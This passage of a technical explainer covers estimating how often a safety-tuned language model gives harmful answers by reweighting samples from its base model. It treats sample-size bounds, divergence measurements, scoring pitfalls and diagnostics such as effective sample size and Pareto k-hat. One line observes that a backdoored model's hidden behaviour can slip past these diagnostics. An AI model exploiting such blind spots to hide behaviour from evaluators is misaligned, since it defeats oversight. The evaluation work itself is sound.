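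where the probability is taken over outputs of p. Getting this below 0.25 takes about 10¹³ samples, while the variance formula guarantees the same accuracy with 8 billion. Chatterjee and Diaconis made no attempt to find the best error bounds, and Li and colleagues note that the first term shrinks only with the fourth root of n, against the usual square root. The KL criterion is therefore most useful for ruling reweighting out: if exp(KL) is far beyond the budget, and the spread is modest by comparison, the attempt will fail.

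### The version for a rare event

An estimate of a rare event's probability can have a small absolute error and still be useless. In Case B above, where tuning added a behaviour, the overall divergence was 0.008 nats, and exp(0.008) is barely more than one sample. An estimate of zero is within 0.001 of the truth there, but it misses the behaviour entirely.

Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore prove a second version in which the estimate has to be close to μ as a ratio. The relevant divergence is then from pₑ, the tuned model's distribution over event outputs alone, to the whole of q. Because q(y) = r·qₑ(y) for every event output, this divergence splits in two:

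KL(pₑ‖q) = ln(1/r) + KL(pₑ‖qₑ).

The number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of this, exp(KL(pₑ‖qₑ))/r. This has the same form as the variance result from the previous section, (1 + χ²ₑ)/r, with exp(KL(pₑ‖qₑ)) in place of 1 + χ²ₑ. For plain sampling, both equal 1/μ.

In Case B, the formula gives 1/r, or ten million samples. In Case A with matching forms it gives 50.

The KL figure can be too low, as in the other version of Case A, where half of the tuned model's harmful answers took a form that made up only one in 400 of the base model's harmful answers. The divergence between the event distributions is 2.3 nats, so the formula gives about 500 samples. But the base model produces the unusual form only once in 20,000 outputs, and no estimate can be right without it. The log-weights are split between two distant values, and their average is close to neither. The variance criterion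 gives about 5,000 samples for 100% error, which is also too few to expect a single answer of the unusual form.

Differences in wording can require far more samples. Suppose the forms match, but the two models' harmful answers are 200 tokens long and diverge by 0.05 nats per token. Case A would then need about 1.1 million samples by the KL criterion and 24 billion by the variance criterion, while plain sampling needs 100,000, even though the base model's event rate is 2,000 times higher.

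This limits how far the two models can diverge within the event. With r/μ = 2,000, reweighting has lower variance than counting only if 1 + χ²ₑ is below 2,000. Under the log-normal model, the KL divergence between the two models' harmful answers can then be at most 3.8 nats, or 0.019 nats per token over 200 tokens. The limit under the KL criterion is twice as high.

### Why the typical run comes out too low

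With heavy-tailed weights, most runs give an estimate that is too low and a few give one that is far too high. Li and colleagues explain that this happens when there are too few samples to include the weights that make up most of the total.

Suppose that in Case A, with the wording differences just described, the developer draws 10,000 outputs from the base model and finds the expected 200 harmful ones. Nine such runs in ten contain none of the heaviest 0.05% of harmful answers, and in those runs the estimate averages only 12% of the true rate. A model that fails once in 100,000 outputs would appear to fail less than once in 800,000. In the remaining tenth, the estimate averages about nine times the true rate.

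The same thing happens to estimates of the variance. In a small constructed example, Yang and colleagues found that most batches of samples badly underestimated the chi-square divergence because they missed the region where the reference model had too little probability. Sanz-Alonso's calculations seem to include such an underestimate. In one example, p and q are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 3.5 apart, which produces log-normal weights like those above. The exact chi-square divergence is exp(12.25) − 1, which gives a sample size of about 170,000. Sanz-Alonso estimated the divergence by simulation with 10⁸ samples and reported a sample size of about 10,000. Most of the divergence comes from draws near 7, and a standard normal variable exceeds 7 about once in 800 billion draws.

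With a cap on output length and no truncation, the variance is finite because the weights have an upper limit, but that limit can be too large for this to help much. If the tuned model can be up to ten times likelier than the base model to choose each token, the upper limit on the weight of a 200-token output is 10²⁰⁰. The number of samples in the worst-case bound from the previous section grows in proportion to this limit, so the bound would be far too large to be useful.

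Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example where the largest possible weight is much smaller, at 1.4¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁴. The example amounts to a text of 100 tokens with two choices at each step, where q picks the first choice half the time and p picks it 70% of the time. The KL criterion gives a sample size of about 3,700, and the variance criterion gives 2.8 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated the average weight with up to a million samples. The standard deviation estimated from the sample stayed fairly small throughout, which wrongly suggested that the estimate had converged.

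### How far tuned models are from their base models

Whether real models resemble the 200-token example depends on how far tuning moves them from their base models. Researchers have published many plots of this divergence but few totals for whole responses, and almost none for harmful responses, the ones that matter here.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest thing to a per-response figure. It compared 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models by the probabilities they assigned to the same 10,000 texts, and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so this is about 270 nats per text, and exp(270) is about 10¹¹⁷.

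That figure probably overstates the problem. The texts came from the Pile, a mixed collection of training text, rather than from either model. The method estimates the KL divergence as half the variance of the log-ratio across texts, so it also counts differences between kinds of text. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits usually changes its answers very little, yet it has a median of 0.44 on the same scale. But even a tenth of the figure, 27 nats, would put exp(KL) in the hundreds of billions.

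Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured the effect of a much lighter form of tuning, which trained a model of about 4 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and adjusted only 0.034% of its parameters. The correct answers to three test tasks became less likely than under the starting model, by averages of 0.15, 1.04 and 1.47 nats per token. These are log-ratios on fixed texts, not KL divergences, but even a drop of 0.15 nats per token would divide the weight of a 200-token answer by about 10¹³. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on example answers, so the distance to the original base model could well be larger.

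The probabilities of the rejected answers changed much more. When Yuan measured the models without the compression used in training, the gap between preferred and rejected text had grown by about 6 nats per token, a factor of about 400, almost entirely because the rejected text had become less likely. These answers were about financial filings and were not harmful, but the result is relevant to Case A. If safety training suppresses harmful text by some factor per token, long harmful answers lose far more probability than short ones, so their weights cannot all be equal. Suppressing text by even 0.05 nats per token makes the weight of a 120-token answer 150 times smaller than that of a 20-token answer.

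The type of training matters too. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models tuned by reinforcement learning stayed consistently closer to their base models than models tuned on example answers. The Qwen Pilot Team found a similar result in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), using a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In answers to competition mathematics problems, one model tuned by reinforcement learning had nearly the same next-token distribution as the base model at more than 83% of positions, and another did at more than 98%. Training on example answers changed the distribution at many more positions.

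Sparse changes can still add up. Two per cent of a 10,000-token answer is 200 positions, and 17% is 1,700.

Several papers find the largest differences at the start of a response. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) locates them in roughly the first ten tokens. The Qwen Pilot Team also found the highest average divergence near the start, with a smaller rise at the end, though individual answers had peaks throughout. By contrast, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that a token's position in the response barely predicted whether the two models diverged there, while the base model's uncertainty predicted it very well.

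Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that reinforcement learning raised the probability of one two-token opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and of another from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. These shifts account for at least 0.7 and 1.2 nats of divergence, which multiply the number of samples needed by only 2 and 3. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports divergences of 1.35 and 2.44 at the first token alone for two kinds of training. If those are in nats, the larger one multiplies the number of samples needed by 11.

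Small differences after the opening can increase the number of samples needed by more than the opening does. In one test by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, the reinforcement-learned Olmo model's answers averaged 9,408 tokens. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token, too small to see on most plots, would add up to 9.4 nats over that length and multiply the number of samples needed by about 12,000. In the same test, when the base model continued openings written by the tuned model, it solved about as many problems as the tuned model did, but its answers averaged 6,831 tokens, which suggests that the models still differ after the opening.

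A change concentrated in the opening would make the rate of harmful answers easier to estimate. If safety training mainly makes the model start with a refusal, then once the tuned model has started to comply, it may continue much as the base model would. The weights of harmful answers would then depend on their first few tokens and vary little after that, as in the favourable version of Case A. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as departing from the base model almost exclusively in the first few tokens.

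Models trained by some newer methods differ from the base model well beyond the opening of the response. The models in *ShallowDefend*, which assess a request before answering it, diverge from the base model throughout the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high divergence throughout the response on safety prompts, but very low divergence on general prompts. A developer who measured such a model's divergence only on ordinary traffic would wrongly conclude that the weights are also well behaved on the prompts where the harmful answers occur.

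## Computing the weights and the estimate

Reweighting requires only a short calculation. Most mistakes come from using probabilities computed with slightly different models or settings than the developer intended. These mistakes can change a weight by orders of magnitude without causing an error message.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the settings.** Write down the exact prompt for each model, including the system prompt and the chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the answer), along with the temperature, the length cap and the stopping rule. Both models must use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.
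2. **Sample from q.** Draw n outputs at temperature 1 without truncation, so that the model's own probabilities are the exact sampling probabilities. Save the ID of every token and its log-probability.
3. **Label.** Apply the fixed yes/no test to every output.
4. **Score under p.** Feed the saved tokens to the tuned model and record the probability it gives to each one in turn. This technique, called teacher forcing, needs only one pass per output because the tokens already exist.
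5. **Add and subtract.** For each model, add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, including the one that ends the output. Subtract q's total from p's to get ln w.
6. **Average.** Exponentiate, add up the weights of the events and divide by n.

Angell and colleagues compute a separate estimate for each prompt in this way, as do Pernice and Aranguri (2026) in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*.

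The two models can use different prompts. A base model may respond better to a plain-text introduction than to a chat template it has never seen. Any way of producing outputs is a valid q, as long as the developer computes each output's probability under q with the prompt that produced it and under p with the prompt used in deployment.

Only the events need scores, since every other term in the average is zero. In Case A, where the base model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, that means 200 outputs out of 10,000. Scoring some harmless outputs is still useful for checking the weights.

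The weight should include the probability of the end token, because base models often continue after a point where a tuned model would stop. If the tuned model ends an answer with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.1, leaving out the end token makes the weight nine times too small. The two models may also use different markers, one for the end of a document and one for the end of a turn. Scoring the base model's marker under the tuned model would then give a weight near zero for every output. Letting either marker stop generation and adding up their probabilities under each model solves this. An output that reaches the length cap has no end token, and its weight is correct as long as the tuned model has the same cap.

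### A worked example

Suppose the reference model is a less safe variant that complies with a request about half the time. Six of its outputs might look like this:

| Output | ln p | ln q | ln w | w | Event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short refusal | −12.3 | −13.2 | 0.9 | 2.46 | No |
| 2. Harmful answer | −148.6 | −142.4 | −6.2 | 0.00203 | Yes |
| 3. Longer refusal | −20.5 | −20.9 | 0.4 | 1.49 | No |
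| 4. Harmful answer | −171.3 | −163.3 | −8.0 | 0.00034 | Yes |
| 5. Short refusal | −9.8 | −10.4 | 0.6 | 1.82 | No |
| 6. Harmful answer | −95.7 | −86.2 | −9.5 | 0.00007 | Yes |

The three event weights add up to 0.00244, and dividing by 6 gives an estimate of 0.00041. Output 2 accounts for 83% of the estimate. If the judge had labelled that answer harmless, the estimate would have been 0.00007.

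The subtraction has to come before the exponentiation because output 2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶² under q, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point.

### Text that changes between sampling and scoring

A tokenizer can usually split the same text in several ways. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, give the example of "The", which Qwen2.5 can write as one token or as "T" followed by "he". A model sometimes samples the unusual version. If the developer saves only the text and tokenizes it again, the scoring software computes the probability of the usual version, which is different and often much higher.

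Dong and Qin measured how often this happens by decoding and re-encoding sampled answers from four models. Re-encoding changed 5.2% of answers in the worst setting, a half-billion-parameter model solving school mathematics problems, and at most 0.4% for the other three models. It never changed more than 0.08% of the tokens. Such changes are rare, but a single affected answer can dominate an estimate if the denominator of its weight comes from the unusual tokens and the numerator from the usual ones.

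Agents are more exposed to this problem because their software often rebuilds the conversation at every turn. Among cases that Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying a chat template preserved the conversation's text in only two of six, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system for training agents that avoids this by keeping the original token IDs of earlier turns and tokenizing only new messages.

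Old logs may contain only the text, not the tokens that were sampled. The exact probability of a text is a sum over every way of splitting it into tokens, which is too hard to compute in general. Dong and Qin cite earlier work in which scoring only the usual split changed the log-likelihood by less than half a percent in most cases. For an output with a log-probability of −150, a half-percent error changes the probability by a factor of about two, although the errors for p and q may partly cancel.

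The set of outputs can change as well. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that filtering responses or postponing long ones makes a batch's composition depend on the outcome. The same thing happens in a measurement if the software drops answers that time out, and the remaining outputs are then no longer a fair sample from q.

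### Software that disagrees about the same model

Reinforcement learning systems usually sample with a fast program such as vLLM and recompute the probabilities in separate training software. The two programs load the same model but round numbers at different points and add them in different orders, so they compute slightly different probabilities for every token. These differences can make training collapse, so researchers have measured them closely.

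*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) compared vLLM with Hugging Face Transformers on three models in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and found an average gap of 0.0004 to 0.0007 nats per token. Under the log-normal model from the previous section, a gap of this size would make weights that should all be 1 scatter by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7 for 200-token answers. For 10,000-token answers, a typical weight would be below 0.03.

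Lower precision makes the gap much larger. When the sampler used an 8-bit format, Li, Zhou and Lan measured a gap of about 0.02 nats per token, which added up to 8.9 nats over long responses, a factor of about 7,000.

The average also hides occasional large differences. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small mean difference but single tokens that differed by nearly 1 nat. Such outliers are more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model picks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model with an ordinary one on about 12 million tokens each. The log-odds of the sampled token differed by more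 than 1 for 1.13% of tokens in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.028% in the ordinary one. The largest differences were 19.4 and 2.1, respectively.

The denominator of each weight should be the probability the sampler recorded for that sample, since the samples were drawn from the sampler's distribution. The numerator should be the sample's probability under the tuned model at the precision it will have in deployment. If the developer serves an 8-bit version, scoring the samples with a 16-bit version estimates the event rate of a different model.

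Higher precision usually narrows the gap. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from a model and scored them with the same model in training software. In BF16, the log-ratios of whole answers spread out as the answers got longer. In FP16, which rounds more finely, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller. But matching the two programs matters more than precision in any single step. Ke and colleagues found that computing one part of the network more precisely in only one program widened the gap in two of three models. When they used the same implementation for sampling and scoring, with calculations that don't depend on batch size, the gap was exactly zero. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) got bit-identical probabilities from two different programs by giving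 both the same low-level routines.

These remedies slow the software down, which is a serious problem in training but a smaller one in measurement. Qi and colleagues considered 32-bit sampling impractical for large training runs because it took nearly three times as long. A developer who runs an evaluation once before release could probably accept that delay.

### The null test

The best protection against all these errors is to score a model against itself. The developer samples a few hundred outputs from a model, keeps the sampler's log-probabilities as q, and scores the same outputs with the same model as p. Every weight should be 1. The developer should run this test on both models, sampling from the tuned one with the serving software. The pattern of any deviations from 1 helps identify the cause.

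| Error | Weights in the null test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, with truncated probabilities recorded | All 1 or lower, falling with length | Turn truncation off |
| Re-tokenized text | Nearly all 1, a few far off | Save token IDs |
| Different chat template or system prompt | Mostly below 1, often from the first token | Compare the prompts' token IDs |
| End token missing from one score | Wrong only at the last position | Include it in both scores |
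| Rounding differences | Scattered around 1, more widely for long outputs | Match software and precision |

This is a demanding test. Landesberg and Narayan found an effective sample size of only 26% for a clone of the model that produced their data, even though identical probabilities would give 100%.

The check misses some errors. If the sampler truncates but records the full probabilities, which is vLLM's default, both scores agree and every weight is 1. To catch this, the developer can count the sampled tokens outside the set that top-p sampling would keep. The count is zero if the sampler truncated, and otherwise should be close to the total probability that the model gave to such tokens. The check also fails to detect an end token left out of both scores, or a wrong prompt used for both sampling and scoring.

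### Dividing by n or by the sum of the weights

The estimate so far divides by n. A common alternative, the self-normalised estimate, divides by the sum of the weights:

Σ w(yᵢ)h(yᵢ) / Σ w(yᵢ).

In the worked example, this gives 0.00042 instead of 0.00041. Statisticians often need this version because they know p or q only up to a constant factor, which cancels in the ratio. Language models give exact probabilities, so the problem rarely arises.

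The delta method, which replaces a ratio with a straight-line approximation, shows what the division costs. Let A be the average of wh, which should be μ, and let B be the average of w, which should be 1. When both are close to their true values,

A/B ≈ μ + (A − μ) − μ(B − 1).

The error is therefore approximately the average of w(h − μ), whose variance is 1/n times the average of w²(h − μ)². Each event contributes w²(1 − μ)² to that average and each harmless output contributes w²μ². Dividing by μ² gives

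relative variance ≈ (1/n) × [(1 − μ)²(1 + χ²ₑ)/r + H],

where H = Σ q(y) w(y)² [1 − h(y)].

Without self-normalisation, the bracket is (1 + χ²ₑ)/r − 1. For a rare event, the first terms of the two brackets are almost the same, so self-normalising adds about H + 1. H depends on how much the two models differ in their harmless outputs, and it does not shrink as the event gets rarer.

H is at least (1 − μ)²/(1 − r), its value when the harmless outputs match perfectly. Substituting this minimum shows that, to this approximation, self-normalising always increases the variance when reweighting needs fewer samples than counting. The increase is small in the toy case from the first section, where a 10% error takes about 1,750 samples instead of 1,525. Now suppose that in Case A the harmful answers match but the harmless ones differ as much as in the 200-token example, where 1 + χ² was 485 million.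 Dividing by n still gives a relative error of 7% with 10,000 samples, but the self-normalised estimate is useless because its divisor depends on weights that the sample has probably missed. If a run misses the outputs that carry 77% of the total weight, its average weight is about 0.23 and the estimate is more than four times too high.

Pernice and Aranguri likewise found that self-normalising did worse when they tried both versions. Self-normalising does keep the estimate from exceeding 1. It also cancels any unknown factor common to all the weights, but such a factor usually comes from an error that the developer should fix.

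### Clipping and smoothing large weights

A few large weights cause most of the variance. In a mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues trained, token ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. One remedy is clipping, which replaces each weight w with the smaller of w and a cap C. Reinforcement learning systems do this routinely. Qi and colleagues describe two versions, one that lowers a large ratio to C and one that sets it to zero, and use C = 3 in their experiments.

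Clipping can only lower a weight, and every event adds a positive amount to the estimate. A clipped event rate is therefore too low on average, by

Σ q(y) h(y) max(w(y) − C, 0).

In the less favourable version of Case A, harmful answers of the unusual form have a weight of 0.1 and the others have a weight of 0.00025. With C = 0.01 and 10,000 samples, clipping cuts the standard error from 71% of the true rate to 8%, but it also lowers the average estimate to 55% of the true rate. The root mean squared error still drops from 71% to 46%, but the clipped estimate is worse for a safety claim because it is an underestimate with a small error bar.

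In training, some bias is acceptable because updates need to be stable. Training settings also do not carry over to this problem. A cap of 3 would change nothing in the example, where every event has a weight far below 1. Many training systems use token-level ratios, which, as Yu and colleagues note, correct each next token but not the text before it, so averaging them does not give the event rate.

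Pareto smoothing is an alternative to a hard cap that tends to add less bias, because it typically lowers the largest weight and changes the others less. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, to the largest weights, then replaces them in order with evenly spaced quantiles of the curve. The usual rule is to smooth the top 3√n weights or the top fifth, whichever is fewer. For a rare event, the developer should apply smoothing to the weights of outputs in which the event occurs, since harmless outputs have most of the largest weights overall.

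Smoothing uses only the weights in the sample, and the standard version caps each weight at the largest one observed. If none of the 200 harmful answers in Case A takes the unusual form, all their weights are nearly equal and smoothing barely changes them. A developer who reports a clipped or smoothed estimate should also report the unmodified one.

### One prompt or many

With several prompts, the developer should estimate the behaviour's rate on each one separately, then average the results, weighting each prompt by how often users send it. Pooling all the outputs gives the same answer only if each prompt's share of the samples matches its share of use. Pooling is riskier with self-normalised estimates, because prompts whose outputs have large importance weights then count for more than their share.

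Heavy-tailed weights make individual prompts look more different than they are. Suppose 100 prompts have the same event rate and wording differences as in the previous section's version of Case A, with 10,000 samples each. About 90 of the estimates would be far too low and about ten far too high. A developer might conclude that ten prompts are dangerous and the rest are fairly safe. The average over all 100 would be much closer to the truth because it uses a million samples, so a developer can sometimes use the overall rate even when the ranking of prompts is unreliable.

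### Why bootstrap intervals can be too narrow

The bootstrap is a popular way to put an interval around an estimate. The developer draws n outputs from the existing sample with replacement, recomputes the estimate, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When the outputs come from many prompts, Landesberg and Narayan resample whole prompts, because outputs from the same prompt are related.

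Resampling cannot produce an output that is missing from the original sample. In the less favourable version of Case A, most runs contain no answer of the unusual form, and the bootstrap interval then extends from about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, well below the true rate of 10⁻⁵. Runs with one or more unusual answers usually give a wider interval that includes the true rate, so the narrowest intervals are the ones that miss it. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 40% of the time.

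Intervals based on the sample's standard error have the same weakness, and more resampling does not help. In Case B, where nearly every run contains no events, the bootstrap interval has zero width.

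## Reading the diagnostics: effective sample size, Pareto k-hat and coverage

An estimate and its interval come from the same weights, so neither can show whether the weights are good enough. Developers therefore check them separately, most often with the effective sample size (ESS).

### Effective sample size

ESS is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

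ESS is n when all n weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than all the others. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, credit the formula to Kong and point out that it does not depend on the quantity being estimated. This is a serious limitation when estimating the probability of a rare event.

In the six-output example from the previous section, the weights add up to 5.77 and their squares to 11.58, so ESS is 2.9 out of 6. Almost all of the ESS comes from the three refusals, which add nothing to the estimate. Applying the same formula to the three harmful answers alone gives 1.4 out of 3.

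The second figure, the event ESS, is the one that determines the error. When the estimate divides by n, its relative variance, as calculated from the sample, is exactly

1/ESSₑ − 1/n,

where ESSₑ is the event ESS. In the example this gives a relative error of 74%. With thousands of samples the second term hardly matters, so an event ESS of 100 means a relative error of about 10%, just as 100 events do in plain sampling. The developer can therefore choose an acceptable error and read the required event ESS from it.

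ESS over all samples instead measures how well they would estimate an average to which every output contributes, such as the quality of the answers. It also matters for the self-normalised estimate. Either figure can be much higher than the other. In Case A, where tuning suppressed a harmful behaviour, suppose the two models differ as much as in the 200-token example, but only on the harmless answers. ESS over all 10,000 samples would then typically be about 10 or lower, while event ESS would be 200. If the models differ that much only on the harmful answers, overall ESS is 98% of the sample size and event ESS is usually below 5.

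There is no agreed threshold for overall ESS. The Wordle experiment described below uses a threshold of 5% of the sample size, and part of the sepsis study uses 10%.

ESS is also too optimistic when the weights vary most. In the 200-token example, 10,000 draws are worth about 0.00002 effective samples, but the formula can never give less than 1. Vehtari, in *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, describes the same problem with standard errors, because a finite sample always has a finite variance even if the underlying distribution does not. Chatterjee and Diaconis warned against variance-based diagnostics because these are themselves importance sampling estimates. They suggested checking that the largest weight's share of the total is below a small limit, such as 1%. In the six-output example, the largest weight is 43% of the total, and the largest event weight is 83% of the event total. Vehtari and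 colleagues note that this share varies a lot between runs, even in large samples.

A high ESS can be misleading, as in the less favourable version of Case A. In runs that miss the unusual form of harmful answer, all 200 event weights are nearly equal and event ESS is 200. When the form appears once, its weight lowers event ESS to 2.2, close to the true value of about 2 given by the variance formula. A developer who repeated the sampling until ESS was high would therefore end up with a run that missed this form, and would report half the true rate every time.

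### Pareto k-hat

Pareto k-hat measures how slowly the largest weights become rarer as their size increases. If the tail follows a power law with shape k, weights ten times as large are 10^(1/k) times as rare, which is 100 times for k = 0.5 but only 18 times for k = 0.8. The weights have infinite variance when k is 0.5 or more and an infinite mean when k is 1 or more.

To estimate k from S weights, Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the same largest weights as in Pareto smoothing. For k other than zero, its density above the cutoff u is

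(1/σ) [1 + k(w − u)/σ]^(−1/k − 1),

where σ sets the scale. The fitted value of k is called k-hat.

Two counts are enough for a rough estimate of k. Suppose 300 of 10,000 weights exceed 4, and 30 of those exceed 24. Raising the threshold sixfold then leaves a tenth as many weights, so k is about ln 6/ln 10, or 0.78. The full fit uses the values of all 300 weights above 4.

Vehtari and colleagues consider the estimate reliable if k-hat is below

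min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7).

For smaller samples, the limit on k-hat comes from a rule of thumb that 10^(1/(1−k)) samples are needed for an error of around 10%. This gives a limit of 0.5 for 100 samples and 0.67 for 1,000. From about 2,200 samples, the limit stays at 0.7, because when k-hat is higher than that, bias dominates the error and the usual error estimate stops working. *New sample size specific diagnostic threshold for Pareto k*, a note on software for the statistics language R, records that this rule replaced fixed limits of 0.5 for "good" and 0.7 for "ok".

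| k | Samples needed | Increase in samples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | about 5 times |
| 0.7 | about 2,000 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | about 1,000 times |

With the example's k of 0.78, the rule requires about 32,000 samples instead of 10,000. These figures are for Pareto-smoothed weights, and raw weights need more samples. R Documentation's *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)* warns that the ESS of a smoothed sample is over-optimistic once k-hat exceeds the limit, so it makes sense to check k-hat first.

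A language model's importance weights always have a finite mean and, with a length cap and no truncation, a finite variance. But if their upper limit is far above any weight in the sample, they behave as if they had no limit. Vehtari and colleagues demonstrated this with a normal p and a Student-t q, using 10,000 draws and up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights were always bounded, but at 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷. By 128 dimensions only a few draws had any practical weight, and k-hat showed the problem. It would also show the problem in the 200-token example, where 10,000 draws would give a value well above 1.

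For a rare event, k-hat has to describe the weights that enter the estimate. Vehtari and colleagues recommend computing a separate k-hat for the product of the weight and the function of interest, here w(y)h(y), where h(y) is the yes/no label. A self-normalised estimate needs both this k-hat and the one for the weights alone, and the larger of the two determines its reliability.

In Case A the fit would use the 300 largest of the 10,000 products, but only 200 are above zero, so the other 100 would be zeros. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, avoids zeros by multiplying the weight by √(1 + h²) instead of h. For a yes/no label, that multiplies event weights by 1.41 and leaves the others unchanged. In Case A the event weights are about 0.0005 and the harmless ones about 1.02, so the largest values would still all come from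 harmless answers. It is simpler to fit the event weights on their own and treat the number of events as the sample size. With 200 events the fit uses the largest 40 weights, and the limit on k-hat is 0.57. With 25 events it would use only five weights.

Fitted this way, k-hat would detect the version of Case A in which harmful answers differ in wording, because the 200 event weights would already be very uneven. It would not detect the version with an unusual form in runs where that form is missing. Vehtari and colleagues accept that one can construct a case where a thick tail looks thin in small samples, and they cite an example by Chatterjee and Diaconis. They say they have not seen this in their simulations or applications, except with very small samples. Those applications are mostly in Bayesian statistics, where distributions tend to be smooth. A language model with a backdoor is different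 because its extra behaviour can be entirely separate from everything else it does.

### The average weight

The weights have an expected value of 1 under q, so their average in a large sample should be close to 1, with a standard error of √(χ²/n). In the toy case from the first section, χ² is 0.25, so the standard error with 1,000 samples is 0.016. An average of 1.05 would be about three standard errors too high and would suggest a mistake in the probabilities.

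An average weight well below 1 can also mean that the sample lacks outputs the tuned model often produces, as in the 200-token example, where the average was about 0.23. But the average can be unstable even in large samples. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry simulated weights with infinite variance and found that their running average still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

This check barely tests the event weights. In Case A, harmful answers contribute 0.00001 to an average of 1. If a scoring error made every event weight 100 times too large, the estimate would be 100 times too high, but the average weight would rise by only 0.001. The developer can't run the same check on the event weights alone, because they should average μ/r and μ is the unknown the developer is trying to estimate.

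### Target-typicality coverage

Landesberg and Narayan propose a diagnostic, target-typicality coverage, that measures how often the reference model produces outputs typical of the tuned model. The developer first computes each output's surprisal per token under p, which is −ln p(y) divided by the number of tokens, and then finds the level that 90% of the tuned model's outputs fall below. The coverage is the share of the reference model's outputs that also fall below this level.

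Two identical models would have 90% coverage. In the toy case, refusals make up 99.9% of the tuned model's outputs and 80% of the reference model's. If refusals have the lowest surprisal per token, coverage is 80%.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend against reweighting if coverage is below 70%. They chose this threshold for detecting differences of about 0.02 in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, with about 5,000 samples, not for an event with a rate of one in 100,000. Coverage leaves out a tenth of the tuned model's behaviour by design, and a rare failure can easily fall in that tenth. It can also give a false alarm, because differences between the two models' harmless answers lower it even if their harmful answers match perfectly.

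The reasoning behind the measure is a lower limit on the error. Take any set of outputs, and let α be the probability that p gives to it and β the probability that q gives to it. Suppose the score for each output in the set has random noise of at least σ. Then

standard error ≥ σ × α/√(βn) × √(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two models within the set. About βn of the samples fall in the set, and their weights average α/β. Noise in their scores therefore adds an error of at least (α/β) × σ × √(βn)/n, which simplifies to σα/√(βn). Unequal weights increase it by the last factor.

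Here, noise means that the same output could get different scores on different occasions, as it might from human raters or a randomly sampled judge. With a fixed yes/no test, σ and the limit are both 0, so the limit gives no information about the event rate. The variance formula from earlier sections covers this case and has almost the same form, with μ in place of α and r in place of β.

Landesberg and Narayan also require the distributions of judge scores for the two models' outputs to have a Bhattacharyya affinity of at least 0.85, which is a measure of their overlap. For a yes/no label, the affinity is √(μr) + √((1 − μ)(1 − r)). It is 0.99 in Case A and 0.9995 in Case B, where tuning added a behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Like coverage, the affinity mostly reflects the common outputs.

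### Healthy readings from modified weights

Landesberg and Narayan tested these diagnostics on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They reweighted answers from a reference model, Llama 3.3 70B, to estimate the average quality of four other set-ups: a clone of the same model, a version with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 scored answers from all five set-ups, so they could compare the estimates with the true averages.

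The raw weights were extremely uneven. Landesberg and Narayan "stabilised" them by replacing each weight with a smoother value based on the judge's score for the answer. This raised ESS from below 1% to above 80% for every set-up except the clone, which started at 26%.

| Set-up | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilised weights | k, raw weights | Target-typicality coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 0.9 | 79.6% |
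| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 1.8 | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 3.1 | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 7.7 | 25.6% |

The k values are reciprocals of the tail index that Landesberg and Narayan report. All four are above 0.7, so the raw weights would have failed the k-hat check even for the clone. After stabilisation, k was below 0.1 for every set-up, and both diagnostics looked excellent. But the stabilised estimates put pairs of set-ups in the right order only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a calibrated judge to score fresh answers from each model gave the right order 94% of the time.

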